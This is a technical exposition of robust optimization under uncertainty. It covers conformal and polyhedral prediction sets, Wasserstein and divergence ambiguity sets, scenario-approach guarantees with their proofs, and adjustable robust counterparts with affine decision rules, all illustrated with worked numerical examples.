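One advantage of coverage is that it protects any constraint, whereas the guarantee of Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus requires a constraint that is concave in the uncertain data, as linear ones are. Their guarantee doesn't apply to a shopkeeper who loses money both when demand exceeds the stock and when it falls short, because that cost is convex in demand. With a set containing only the forecast, the shopkeeper would order exactly the forecast amount and expect no loss, but actual demand would almost always differ.

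### Prediction regions shaped by the decision

Conformal prediction builds sets for a chosen level of coverage. The planner takes any forecasting method and, for example, 300 past cases that were not used to fit it, and scores each case by how far the outcome was from the forecast. For 90% coverage, the planner sorts the scores and uses the 271st smallest as the radius. The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome whose score is within that radius. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 301, so the set contains the outcome with probability at least 271/301, just over 90%. This guarantee holds for any distribution and any forecasting method, though a poor forecast makes the radius larger.

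The 90% coverage is an average over all cases, so it may be lower for some kinds of case and higher for others. The planner's choice of score also determines the shape of the set. Scoring by the largest single error gives a box, and scoring by Euclidean distance gives a ball. Neither shape is based on the decision at hand.

Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, instead learn the set's shape from its effect on the decision. Their score is the largest of several weighted sums of the forecast errors, so the set is a polyhedron with one flat face for each sum. The algorithm turns and shifts these faces to minimize the worst-case cost of the resulting robust decision while keeping the required share of the learning data inside the set.

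The argument about ranks no longer holds after this fitting, because the algorithm has placed the faces to suit the learning cases, and a new case is more likely than any of them to fall outside. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the learned shape and recompute the radius on a separate batch of data, which restores the guarantee. When they skipped this step in a test with four uncertain outcomes, coverage fell below the 90% target.

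In one simulated problem, the decision maker divides a single unit between two actions with uncertain costs. All four sets below covered about 90% of new cases. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Set | Area | Worst-case cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal box | 1.13 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| Conformal ball | 1.05 | 0.178 | 0.034 |
| Polyhedron fitted for smallest area | 0.59 | 0.129 | 0.049 |
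| Polyhedron fitted to the decision | 0.72 | 0.054 | 0.032 |

The set fitted to the decision was about a fifth larger than the smallest set but had less than half its worst-case cost, because a small set can still extend far in a direction that sharply raises the cost.

The last column reports regret, which measures how far a decision falls short of the best one available, and the plain box did about twice as well on it as the learned set. Worst-case cost measures each decision against that method's own set, so part of the learned set's improvement on that measure comes from leaving out high-cost outcomes. The experiment shows that learning the shape gives a better worst-case guarantee at the same coverage, but not that the decisions themselves turn out better.

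The advantage in worst-case cost also varied with the task. On records of heating and cooling loads in buildings, the learned set had the lowest worst-case cost among methods with a coverage guarantee. In a stock-ordering problem, an existing method that surrounds simulated outcomes with small balls did better.

The error bound in Chen and colleagues favours using more of the data to learn the shape than to set the radius, but when they left too few cases for the radius, the radius became unstable and coverage could drop below 90%. With 600 learning cases, exact fitting took more than five minutes on average, while an approximation took two seconds but had a worst-case cost about 5% higher.

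### Sets of distributions

The distributions that a test does not reject form an ambiguity set, which a planner can also use directly. Distributionally robust optimization picks the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in the set. The set is usually a ball around the nominal distribution, which gives each past record equal weight. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, describe the radius as the modeller's control over how conservative the problem is. At radius zero, the set contains only the nominal distribution, and the problem becomes an ordinary stochastic program.

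Which distributions count as close depends on the distance used. A divergence, such as the chi-squared or relative entropy, compares probabilities outcome by outcome. A divergence ball around the plant's records can include distributions in which 27.5 kg crates are more common, but none with a weight that nobody has recorded. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.1 kg includes a distribution in which 2% of consignments shift from 25 kg to 30 kg.

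In theory, the planner can choose the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. This has the same weakness as coverage. For more than two uncertain quantities, the Wasserstein radius that the general theory prescribes shrinks only at the rate N^(−1/d), where N is the number of records and d is the number of quantities. With ten quantities, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as many records. The planner can instead require only that the worst-case cost over the ball is an upper bound on the out-of-sample cost, which can hold even when the true distribution lies outside the ball.

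Cross-validation chooses the radius without regard to containment. The planner splits the records into several parts, sets one aside, solves the problem on the others for a range of radii, and measures the cost of each decision on the part set aside. The planner repeats this for each part and keeps the radius with the lowest average cost.

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* criticizes both methods. A 95% confidence level is unrelated to the decision problem, and in some examples the usual levels lead to a high out-of-sample cost. Cross-validation measures only expected cost. Robust decisions are not guaranteed to have a lower expected cost than nominal ones, and any gain is likely to be small. If only expected cost mattered, the planner should also consider optimistic decisions, which assume the best distribution in the ball. Considering both optimistic and robust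 decisions can always lower the out-of-sample cost, but optimistic decisions leave the planner more exposed to the model errors that the ball was meant to protect against.

### The mean–sensitivity frontier

The alternative in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* is to measure robustness separately and plot it against expected cost. The measure, worst-case sensitivity, is the rate at which a decision's worst expected cost rises as the ball begins to grow from nothing. For a small ball of size ε,

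worst expected cost ≈ nominal expected cost + g(ε) × sensitivity,

where g(ε) is ε itself for most of the sets and √ε for smooth divergences such as the chi-squared. Solving the robust problem for a range of sizes therefore traces a curve of near-best trade-offs between the two terms on the right.

Each family of sets has its own sensitivity. For the chi-squared ball, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. For a ball that limits the total change in probabilities, it is half the gap between the highest and lowest cost. Another set is called "budgeted", although it limits probabilities and not deviations. It lets no outcome become more than 1 + ε times as likely as its nominal probability. Its sensitivity is the gap between the average cost and the lowest cost, because the worst distribution in a small set of this kind makes nearly every outcome slightly more likely and takes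 that probability from the best one. A small budgeted set therefore guards against the best outcome being rarer than expected, and the size of the worst losses doesn't enter the measure.

This explains why, in the ordering problem from the introduction, the budgeted order of 18 units can be less robust than the nominal order of 24. The retailer buys units at 2, sells them at 10, and pays a penalty of 4 for each unit of unmet demand, and unsold units are worthless. The 100 simulated demands are mostly small, but about one in ten comes from a population with ten times the average demand. The nominal order has a long tail of costly outcomes. The budgeted order narrows the gap between average and best outcomes but makes that tail longer. A chi-squared ball raises the order to 44 units, which shortens the tail.

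The remedy is to look at the nominal solution's costs before choosing a set. Here the long tail of high costs rules out the budgeted set. A Wasserstein ball doesn't help either, because the sensitivity it targets is the same for every order between the lowest and highest recorded demand. The robust order stays at 24 units as the radius grows, then jumps outside that range. The conflict is milder in other problems. In a portfolio of 30 industries, the budgeted set and two alternatives each reduced the sensitivity that the others target.

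To choose the set's size, the retailer can use the frontier to see how much expected profit is lost for each reduction in sensitivity. A small chi-squared ball reduces the sensitivity from 211 to 190 and the expected profit from 13.2 to 10.3, a loss of 22%. Going to 44 units reduces the sensitivity only a little further, to 186, and leaves an expected profit of 3.3. No point on the frontier is correct in itself, but 44 units looks like a poor trade-off.

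When the whole curve is this unfavourable, changing the business may help more than changing the set. Suppose the supplier agrees to take back unsold units at 0.75 each, for an upfront fee equal to the average payout. At 44 units, the sensitivity falls to 178 and the expected profit stays at 3.3. A real supplier would probably charge more, which would offset some of the gain.

### Choosing what to protect against

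Tests and frontiers help a planner who has already decided which kind of failure matters. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RobustOPT*, built a modelling assistant that has to get that decision from its user. The assistant uses large language models to turn a plain-language description into an uncertain optimization problem, derive the robust counterpart and write the solver code. Before deriving the counterpart, it asks about anything the description leaves open. Some gaps are factual, such as a missing budget, but others remain even when the data are complete.

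One of their examples is a manufacturer who buys 20 interchangeable parts from four suppliers before prices are settled. The manufacturer knows each supplier's price range but must still decide whether the plan should survive all four charging their highest price at once. A box-shaped uncertainty set requires this, while a set that limits the combined size of the increases does not.

In another example, an investor's research desk supplies a matrix describing the likely errors in two forecast returns. The investor can use the full matrix, which gives an ellipsoid of possible errors, or only the range it implies for each asset, which is 3 percentage points either way for one and 4 for the other. If the investor splits the money equally between the assets, the largest loss from forecast errors is 2.69 points under the ellipsoid and 3.50 under the separate ranges, even though both sets come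 from the same matrix.

The choice of uncertainty set can also change the plan. Jin and colleagues describe a service provider that divides 20 blocks of work among five sites whose costs depend on shared factors. If the factors must stay within a ball, the best plan has a worst-case cost of 8,389 yuan. If each factor can reach its limit independently, the same plan could cost up to 10,336 yuan. Moving nearly eight of the 20 blocks to other sites lowers that worst-case cost to 9,761 yuan.

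Once the user had settled such questions, the rest was largely mechanical. The assistant found the correct optimum in all 40 test problems whose descriptions specified every modelling choice. However, a derivation can give the correct optimum even when it is wrong about which quantities vary together. Suppose a buyer splits an order between two suppliers, and one supplier's surcharge rises exactly as the other's falls. A derivation that takes the worst surcharge for each supplier separately can still find the right plan when one supplier is much more expensive, because the best plan avoids that supplier anyway. When the base prices are equal, an even split has a surcharge of exactly one half per unit, but the faulty derivation gives a surcharge of 1 for every split and so misses the benefit of dividing the order. To catch such errors, the assistant compares the original problem with its robust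 counterpart at several decisions besides the optimal one.

The manufacturer could learn from a long price history how often the four suppliers had charged their highest prices together. It would still have to decide how rare that must be before ignoring it in the plan.

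## Guarantees from sampled scenarios

A planner with a long record of past cases can skip designing an uncertainty set. In the scenario approach, the planner instead draws N cases, called scenarios, and looks for the best plan that satisfies the constraints in all of them. The theory bounds the plan's violation probability for cases outside the sample. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, gave the first explicit bound of this kind.

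Suppose again that all crates in a consignment weigh the same and that the haulier has records of N past consignments. The scenario plan is the largest load that would have been legal for all of them, so it depends only on the consignment with the heaviest crates. This plan can be overweight on more than 5% of future trips only if all N records came from the lighter 95% of consignments. The chance of that is at most 0.95^N, which falls below one in a million at N = 270. The haulier does not need to know how the weights are distributed to use this bound.

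### The theorem

Most plans involve more than one decision. The sharpest general result dates from 2008, when Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, tightened the earlier bound for problems with any number of decision variables, d. The problem must be convex, so that any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. If V is the violation probability of the scenario plan, then

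chance that V > ε ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from N. The right-hand side is a binomial tail: the chance of fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N, as for the lorry.

As with the sets built from statistical tests, the guarantee involves two probabilities. The violation level ε limits the chance that the plan fails in the next case. The probability on the left is the chance that the sample produces a plan that exceeds this limit, which can happen when an unlucky draw misses the troublesome cases. The planner caps this chance at a small number β, and 1 − β is the confidence.

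With 10 decision variables, a 5% violation level and a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails, solving the formula gives N = 643. Many papers use a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

This version, which appears in *From Global to Local* (2026), gives 953, almost 50% more. *The wait-and-judge scenario approach applied to antenna array design* (Carè, Garatti and Campi, 2019) quotes a tighter explicit formula, which gives 772.

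| Decision variables | Violation level | Chance that the guarantee fails | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | one in a million | 270 |
| 10 | 5% | one in a million | 643 |
| 10 | 5% | one in a trillion | about 985 |
| 10 | 1% | one in a million | about 3,260 |
| 100 | 5% | one in a million | about 3,070 |

Confidence is cheap, because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. A stricter violation level is expensive, and so are extra decision variables.

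A single case can impose many constraints, and it counts toward V if the plan breaks any of them. The planner therefore doesn't have to divide the permitted probability of violation among the constraints, as they would with the classical bounds.

### Why the sample is enough

The proof uses support constraints, which are sampled cases whose removal changes the solution. With two decision variables and linear constraints, the best plan is usually at a corner where two lines cross, and removing any other line does not change it. A convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints, however many cases the planner draws.

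Take a problem that always has exactly d of them, which Campi and Garatti call fully supported.

1. Choose any d of the N cases and solve the problem for those alone. Let v be the violation probability of the resulting plan. These d cases determine the full solution only if their plan also satisfies the other N − d cases. Because the cases are independent, the chance of that is (1 − v)^(N−d).
2. A bad outcome needs some group of d cases whose plan has v above ε and still passes this test. There are C(N, d) groups, so the chance of a bad outcome is at most C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d). This was the earlier bound.
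3. That bound is loose because it treats every group as if its v were only just above ε. The actual distribution of v follows from a simple fact: exactly one group determines the solution, so the chances for all the groups must add up to 1. This has to hold for every sample size, and only one distribution makes it hold, in which v is at most a with probability a^d.
4. Averaging (1 − v)^(N−d) over the part of this distribution above ε, and multiplying by the number of groups, gives the binomial tail exactly.

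The distribution of the data drops out at the third step, so the planner doesn't need to know it. With 10 variables, a 5% violation level and a failure chance of one in 100,000, the earlier bound required 1,344 cases and the new, sharper one requires 581.

Problems with fewer support constraints do at least as well, so the formula is still an upper bound for them. No tighter bound can hold for all convex problems, because fully supported ones attain it. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) uses fully supported problems to connect the theory with conformal prediction.

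### Discarding cases

A plan that must survive every sampled case is at the mercy of the strangest one. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, let the planner drop k cases to improve the objective. The guarantee then holds with confidence 1 − β if

C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k + d − 1.

The planner may use any rule to choose which cases to drop, including dropping whichever one currently worsens the objective most, provided that the final plan violates all the dropped cases. The factor in front accounts for the planner's freedom to choose the most convenient k cases.

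In one example, the planner fits a cubic curve to 2,000 points and looks for the narrowest band around it that contains them all. The planner then uses the band to predict where the next point will fall.

| Points discarded | Width of the band | Bound on the chance of missing the next point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

The first ten points account for 1.76 of the total reduction of 4.02. Dropping 90 points removes 4.5% of the sample, but the certified risk is more than twice that. The gap closes as the sample grows. A planner who tries several values of k must add up the chances of failure, but this matters little here because each is one in ten billion.

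Drawing fewer cases would also loosen the plan, but much less reliably. In a one-variable example, Campi and Garatti compare drawing 15 cases and discarding none with drawing 552 and discarding 93. Either plan has about a 1 in 28 chance of exceeding a violation probability of 20%. But the violation probability averages only 6% for the plan from 15 cases, compared with 17% for the plan from 552, so the 15-case plan usually gives up far more performance than the 20% limit requires.

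Discarding scenarios can increase the permitted load, as the haulier's 400 consignments from the previous section show. The chi-squared set allowed only 146 crates because of its convex bound. If the haulier had decided beforehand to discard the eight heaviest consignments from the sample, the heaviest one left would have had 26 kg crates, and the lorry could have carried 153. With 95% confidence, this load is overweight on at most 3.6% of trips, within the 5% the haulier accepts.

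The theorem controls how often the plan fails but not how close its cost comes to the best possible. Campi and Garatti prove a result about cost only for when the discarded scenarios are chosen optimally, and finding that choice can take too long. *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) still lists the lack of explicit performance bounds as a weakness of the method.

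### Judging the risk afterwards

Many large problems have far fewer support constraints than variables, and the 2008 theorem is then too pessimistic. Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, let the planner solve the problem first, count the support constraints and then read off the risk. For each possible count k, let t be the solution between 0 and 1 of

β/(N + 1) × Σ C(m, k) t^(m−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k), where the sum runs over m = k, …, N.

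The certified risk is 1 − t, and the chance that it is too low is at most β, whatever the count turns out to be.

Their example is to find the smallest sphere that contains 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions. The problem has 101 decision variables, so the 2008 theorem bounds the probability that a new point falls outside the sphere at 15.17%. The solution had only 28 support constraints, which lowers the bound to 6.71%. The true probability was 3.67%.

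The 2008 formula would not be valid with 28 in place of 101, because the number of support constraints depends on the sample. A problem known in advance to have exactly 28 support constraints would get a bound of 5.97%, so learning the count after sampling loosens the bound only slightly. When the count is close to the number of variables, the new bound is slightly worse than the old one.

Counting support constraints can go wrong when cases tie. Eight of the haulier's 400 consignments tie for heaviest, so removing any one of them changes nothing, and strictly speaking the problem has no support constraints. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026), a software package for scenario problems, instead counts the smallest group of cases that reproduces the solution, which for the lorry is a single consignment. Its upper bound on the risk holds despite ties. The package also computes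 a lower bound, which can show that a plan is more cautious than intended, but this bound can fail when there are ties.

Carè and colleagues applied the method to an array of 100 ring-shaped antennas. The designer chooses how strongly to drive each antenna so that the array's sensitivity in every direction stays close to a target. Without errors in the driving strengths, the nominal design misses the target by at most 0.0138. Small errors make it perform much worse, with an average miss of 0.0519 over a million simulated error patterns. They then designed arrays for samples of error patterns and tested each array on a million new patterns.

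| Error patterns sampled | Worst miss in the sample | Support constraints | Certified risk | Simulated risk | Average miss on new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0140 | 9 | 32.2% | 10.2% | 0.0364 |
| 250 | 0.0142 | 15 | 14.0% | 5.9% | 0.0144 |
| 500 | 0.0144 | 17 | 9.9% | 4.3% | 0.0145 |
| 1,000 | 0.0148 | 28 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 0.0147 |
| 2,500 | 0.0153 | 42 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0.0148 |

The risk is the chance that a new pattern causes a bigger miss than any in the sample. With 500 patterns, the 2008 theorem would have guaranteed only that this risk was at most about 29%. The worst miss in that sample was 4% above the nominal design's figure, a small increase for a design that works. The certified risk is two to three times the simulated risk throughout, mostly because the bound is allowed only a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

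The theorem, like any guarantee based on the violation probability, limits how often a plan fails but not how badly. The first row shows this weakness. Only a tenth of the new patterns exceeded the threshold, but some did so by a wide margin, and the average miss was more than twice that of the other scenario designs.

Planners can also use the certificate to decide when to stop collecting data. *Data-Driven Robust Dynamic Wireless Charging Lane Planning with Tunable Profit–Risk Trade-off* (2026) plans road lanes that charge electric vehicles as they drive. The certified risk fell from 1.7% with 200 scenarios to about 0.6% with 1,000, meeting the 1% target at 600. Raising the tolerated risk from 0.6% to 1.4% cut the annual cost from $12.1 million to $11.0 million, or about 9%. A planner who checks the certificate repeatedly and stops the first time it meets the target should split the permitted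 chance of failure among the checks.

A designer can use the same data to certify properties that the design was not optimized for. In a control problem in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (2026), the original design had eight support constraints and a certified risk of 1.64%. Certifying an additional property after the design was complete raised the count used in the risk bound to 193 and the bound itself to 13.91%.

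### Without convexity

Convexity limits the number of support constraints to d. Without it, for example when decisions must be whole numbers, a plan can depend on many more cases. Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues (2014) noted in *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* that existing methods for such problems, which were based on statistical learning theory, needed large samples and usually gave cautious plans.

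Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the wait-and-judge approach to these problems. They count how many cases are enough to reproduce the decision, which doesn't have to come from an optimization. Garatti and Campi's *Non-convex scenario optimization* (2025) shows that the main wait-and-judge results remain valid without convexity.

Finding a small group of cases that reproduces the solution requires solving a hard problem repeatedly, and the certificate applies only to the optimal solution, which the planner may never find. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) avoids both problems for constraints in which the uncertain part is added to the part that depends on the decision. Its guarantees are more conservative, but the planner can compute them with almost no effort before solving the problem, and they also cover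 suboptimal plans.

Peng, Chen and Johansson (2025), in *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, study problems in which one player minimizes a cost that another maximizes. They prove a guarantee when each player's set of strategies is convex. When the sets are not convex, they find a basic obstacle to a tight bound and give a looser one.

### Where the cases come from

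The guarantee depends on the cases being independent draws from the distribution that will apply when the plan is in use. Carè and colleagues stress that this independence is between cases, and that the quantities within a case may depend on each other in any way. This removes the problem of the faulty scale that overloaded the lorry under the square-root rule, because if each case is a whole consignment, the data already include the effect of a scale that makes every crate heavy at once. But 643 consignments weighed in one week on a scale that drifts from month to month are not 643 independent cases, and the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

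Cases can come from observation or from a simulation model, but a guarantee based on simulated cases is only as good as the model. Both methods need something to sample from, and it is clear enough what that is for crate weights but much less clear for human values.

If conditions change after the sample is drawn, the violation probability can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For example, if 3% of consignments start coming from a new supplier, a violation probability certified at 5% becomes at most 8%. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the same kind of adjustment for a conformal guarantee.

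Most records contain too few cases to certify that failures are rare. Even with a single decision variable, certifying a violation probability of one in 10,000 at the usual confidence takes about 138,000 cases. With ten variables and a violation probability of one in 1,000, Campi and Garatti's 2008 formula gives 29,513 cases, allowing a one in 100,000 chance that the certification fails.

The plan can also change the distribution, as when a supplier packs crates more heavily after learning that the haulier has left a margin. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies this problem. The planner draws cases under the current plan and solves for a new one, and the guarantee covers the new plan under the old plan's distribution. The distribution may shift again once the new plan is in use, so the guarantee holds in actual operation only if re-solving returns the plan already in place.

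## Decisions that can wait until some data are known

In the examples so far, the planner settles the whole plan before any of the data are known, but often only part of it has to be settled that early. Suppose a wholesaler buys stock today for n shops. Their total demand will be at most 10 pallets, but any one shop may need all 10. If the wholesaler also fixes the deliveries today, every shop must get 10 pallets, so the wholesaler must buy 10n. If the wholesaler can decide the deliveries after the shops have ordered, 10 pallets are enough.

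With ten shops and a forecast of one pallet each, the nominal stock is 10 pallets. The fixed plan needs 100 pallets, a price of robustness of 900%, while the plan that waits needs only 10, a price of zero. Both plans protect against the same demands. The fixed plan needs more stock because the robust counterpart treats each constraint separately, so the limit on total demand has no effect.

The stock is a here-and-now decision and the deliveries are wait-and-see decisions. Some variables in a model aren't decisions, but fixing them in advance can also make a plan too cautious, as with the spare variable in the introduction. *Robust Multistage Decision Making* (Delage and Iancu, 2015) gives the example of a retailer who orders once, at 0.5 per unit, before seeing a demand between 0 and 2. Each leftover unit costs 1, and so does each unit of unmet demand. To keep the problem linear, the planner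 adds one variable for leftovers and one for shortages. If both are fixed in advance, they must be large enough for a demand of 0 and a demand of 2 at once. The best order is then zero, with a worst-case cost of 2, although ordering one unit would never cost more than 1.5. The planner finds this better order by letting the two variables depend on demand, even though the order can't.

### The adjustable robust counterpart

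Ben-Tal, Goryashko, Guslitzer and Nemirovski introduced the general model in *Adjustable robust solutions of uncertain linear programs* (2004). Let x be the here-and-now decisions, y the wait-and-see decisions and ζ the uncertain data. The ordinary robust counterpart requires one x and one y that satisfy the constraints for every ζ in the uncertainty set. The adjustable robust counterpart requires only one x such that, for every ζ in the set, some y satisfies the constraints. The planner therefore chooses a decision rule y(ζ), which gives a decision for each value of the data. If only part of the data will be known in time, the rule can depend only on that part.

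The adjustable plan can't have a higher worst-case cost than the fixed one, because a rule that ignores the data is still allowed. The saving can be arbitrarily large. Nemirovski, in *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization*, minimizes x₁ subject to

x₂ ≥ ½ζx₁ + 1 and x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂,

where ζ lies between 0 and some ρ below 1. If both variables are fixed in advance, the first constraint must hold at ζ = ρ and the second at ζ = 0, which forces x₁ up to 2/(1 − ρ). That is 20 when ρ is 0.9 and 200 when ρ is 0.99. If x₂ can wait for ζ, x₁ = 4 is always enough.

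In other problems, waiting saves nothing in the worst case. If each of the n shops may need up to 10 pallets regardless of the others, the wholesaler must stock 10n either way, because all the shops may order 10 on the same day. This is the earlier result about constraints with no data in common. Nemirovski's proof supposes that every fixed plan fails, so that for each plan some value of the data breaks one of the constraints. For each constraint, it takes a suitably weighted average of the values that break it. Because the constraints share no data and the set is convex, these averages together form a single point in the set. No decision satisfies all the constraints at that point, so seeing the data first wouldn't have helped.

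The value of waiting depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. A planner who uses a box for separate constraints, perhaps only for simplicity, has already assumed that waiting has no worst-case benefit.

### Why the exact problem is hard

A decision rule is a function, and a computer can't search through all functions. Restricting the search to a flexible family doesn't help much, because a single polynomial of degree 10 in 20 uncertain quantities has about 30 million coefficients.

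Delage and Iancu prove that the problem is NP-hard using 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of determining whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-term clauses. Each uncertain number between 0 and 1 stands for one true-or-false variable. Each wait-and-see decision stands for one clause and must be at least as large as each of its three terms. Setting every decision to 1 in advance always meets these requirements. Waiting lowers the worst-case cost only if no assignment satisfies every clause, so even finding out whether waiting helps is as hard as solving the puzzle.

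Dynamic programming can find an exact rule when a few numbers summarize the past. For a warehouse with one product, the current stock is enough if the demands lie in a box. With a budget of uncertainty, the rule also needs the amount of the budget already used. A general uncertainty set may require the whole history of demand, and the computation then grows too fast to be practical.

### Affine rules

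The 2004 paper's remedy was to allow only affine rules, in which each later decision is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each uncertain quantity:

y = y₀ + y₁ζ₁ + y₂ζ₂ + … .

The planner chooses the coefficients now and applies the rule when the data arrive. To see why this is tractable, take one constraint with one decision of each kind:

(p₀ + Σ pₖζₖ)x + qy ≤ r₀ + Σ rₖζₖ.

Substituting the rule for y and collecting the terms in each ζₖ gives

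(p₀x + qy₀ − r₀) + Σ (pₖx + qyₖ − rₖ)ζₖ ≤ 0.

This is an ordinary robust linear constraint whose unknowns are x and the coefficients of the rule. If each ζₖ lies between −1 and 1, the worst case is

p₀x + qy₀ + Σ |pₖx + qyₖ − rₖ| ≤ r₀,

and extra variables remove the absolute values as before. The sum is the safety margin. When y is fixed in advance, every yₖ is zero and the margin contains the full |pₖx − rₖ|. With an affine rule, the planner can choose yₖ to cancel some or all of that term. If ζₖ won't be known in time, yₖ has to stay at zero.

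The derivation needs q to be certain, a condition called fixed recourse. If q is uncertain, the substitution multiplies uncertain quantities together. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* that linear constraints then remain tractable if the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid. They generally do not if the set is a box, even though a box is the simplest shape. Quadratic rules lead to the same difficulty.

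For the wholesaler, the affine rule "deliver what each shop orders" is exactly optimal because the uncertainty set has so few corners. With fixed recourse, a single linear program can find one shared here-and-now decision and the best later decision for each corner. Every other point in the set is a weighted average of corners, and the same average of the corner decisions works there. A box with 20 quantities has more than a million corners, which makes this method impractical, but the wholesaler's set has only n + 1: no demand at all, or all 10 pallets at one of the n shops. A set with one more corner than it has dimensions is called a simplex. The weights on its corners are affine functions of the data, so the resulting rule is affine too.

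This optimality is easily lost. In *On the Power and Limitations of Affine Policies in Two-Stage Adaptive Optimization* (2012), Bertsimas and Goyal show that when the uncertainty set has just two more corners than a simplex, the best affine rule can have almost twice the worst-case cost of the best rule of any kind. With m constraints, this ratio can grow almost as fast as √m, and it grows no faster than √m if the here-and-now decisions have non-negative coefficients. For budgeted sets, *On the Optimality of Affine Policies for Budgeted Uncertainty Sets* (2018) gives a bound on the ratio that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of decisions, provided that the coefficients of the later decisions are fixed and non-negative.

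Affine rules are also optimal in one important problem with many periods. Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo (2009), in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Multi-stage Robust Optimization*, study a single quantity, such as the stock of one product. In each period the planner changes it by an amount within fixed limits, and then an uncertain disturbance from a known interval changes it again. The cost of ordering is linear, and the cost of holding or lacking stock is convex. They prove that some affine rule based on past disturbances achieves the lowest worst-case cost. If the stock costs are piecewise linear, a linear program whose size grows with the square of the number of periods can find the rule. Small changes to the assumptions produce counterexamples, and the theorem does not cover a warehouse where two products compete for space.

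The result is surprising because dynamic programming gives a rule with a bend in it, which is to order up to a target level, or nothing if the stock is already above it. An affine rule can match its worst case because it can spend more than necessary in easier cases without exceeding that worst case. Suppose a shop starts with 4 units, sees a demand d between 0 and 10, and then reorders at £1 per unit. Leftover units cost £1 each and unmet demand costs £3 per unit. The best rule is to order nothing up to a demand of 4 and d − 4 beyond it, which costs at most £6. The affine rule "order 0.6d" also costs at most £6, but at a demand of 4 it costs £4.80, while the best rule costs nothing.

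Delage and Iancu therefore recommend using such a rule only for the decision due now, then solving the remaining problem again when new data arrive. A shop that has seen a demand of 4 would then order nothing. A planner who minimizes expected cost doesn't face this problem, because waste in any possible case raises the expected cost.

### Prepared plans and added scenarios

Affine rules don't suit yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a depot, because they can give fractional values. Bertsimas and Caramanis developed finite adaptability, in which the planner prepares k complete plans in advance and picks one when the data arrive. When k = 1, this is the ordinary robust counterpart.

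With two shops and a total demand of at most 10 pallets, a single plan needs a stock of 20 pallets. Two plans need 15, with one delivering 5 pallets to the first shop and 10 to the second, and the other doing the reverse. In general, k plans need 10 + 10/k pallets, so adding a second plan achieves half of the possible saving, and four plans achieve three quarters.

The difficult part is dividing the uncertainty set among the plans. Postek and den Hertog (2016) do this step by step. They solve the problem with one plan, identify the data values that limit it, and split the set so that these values fall in different parts. For the two shops, the limiting cases are 10 pallets at the first shop and 10 at the second, and any plan that has to cover both needs at least 20.

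Zeng and Zhao's column-and-constraint generation (2013) is a method for solving two-stage problems exactly. It adapts the method from the introduction in which the planner adds the worst data values to a list and solves again. All the scenarios on the list share the here-and-now decision, but each gets its own later decision. The planner adds the scenario in which even the best later decision is most expensive, or one in which no later decision works. Solving for the list gives a lower bound on the true worst-case cost, because the list leaves scenarios out. If every scenario has a later decision that works, the search for the worst scenario gives an upper bound, and the planner stops when the two bounds meet.

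The new variables are the "columns" in the method's name. Researchers often use the method for the two-stage scheduling of power plants. Finding the worst scenario is a hard problem, but the list of scenarios often stays short.

### A distillation column with adjustable settings

Schwientek and colleagues measured the value of later adjustment for a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. The column's height and diameter and the size of its heat exchangers are here-and-now decisions. Operators can later adjust the heat input and the reflux ratio, which determines how much condensed liquid flows back into the column. The uncertain data were the load (60% to 120% of nominal), the share of methyl formate in the feed (78% to 82%), and a thermodynamic factor that could be off by 10%.

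They combined low, middle and high values of the three quantities and added the nominal case, which gave 28 scenarios. A procedure similar to column-and-constraint generation that started with only the nominal scenario needed just six of them. It cut the computing time from more than seven hours to about 20 minutes and gave the same trade-off between building and running costs.

The table compares the designs on that trade-off. Costs are scaled so that the highest nominal cost of each kind is 1, and the running cost shown for each robust design is its cost in its worst scenario.

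| | Nominal | Robust, adjustable settings | Robust, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest building cost | 0.339 | 0.387 | 0.504 |
| Lowest running cost | 0.902 | 0.945 | 1.253 |
| Diameter (m) | 0.96–1.01 | 1.07–1.13 | 1.26–1.37 |
| Reflux ratio | 0.59–0.77 | 0.63–0.83 | 1.27–1.71 |

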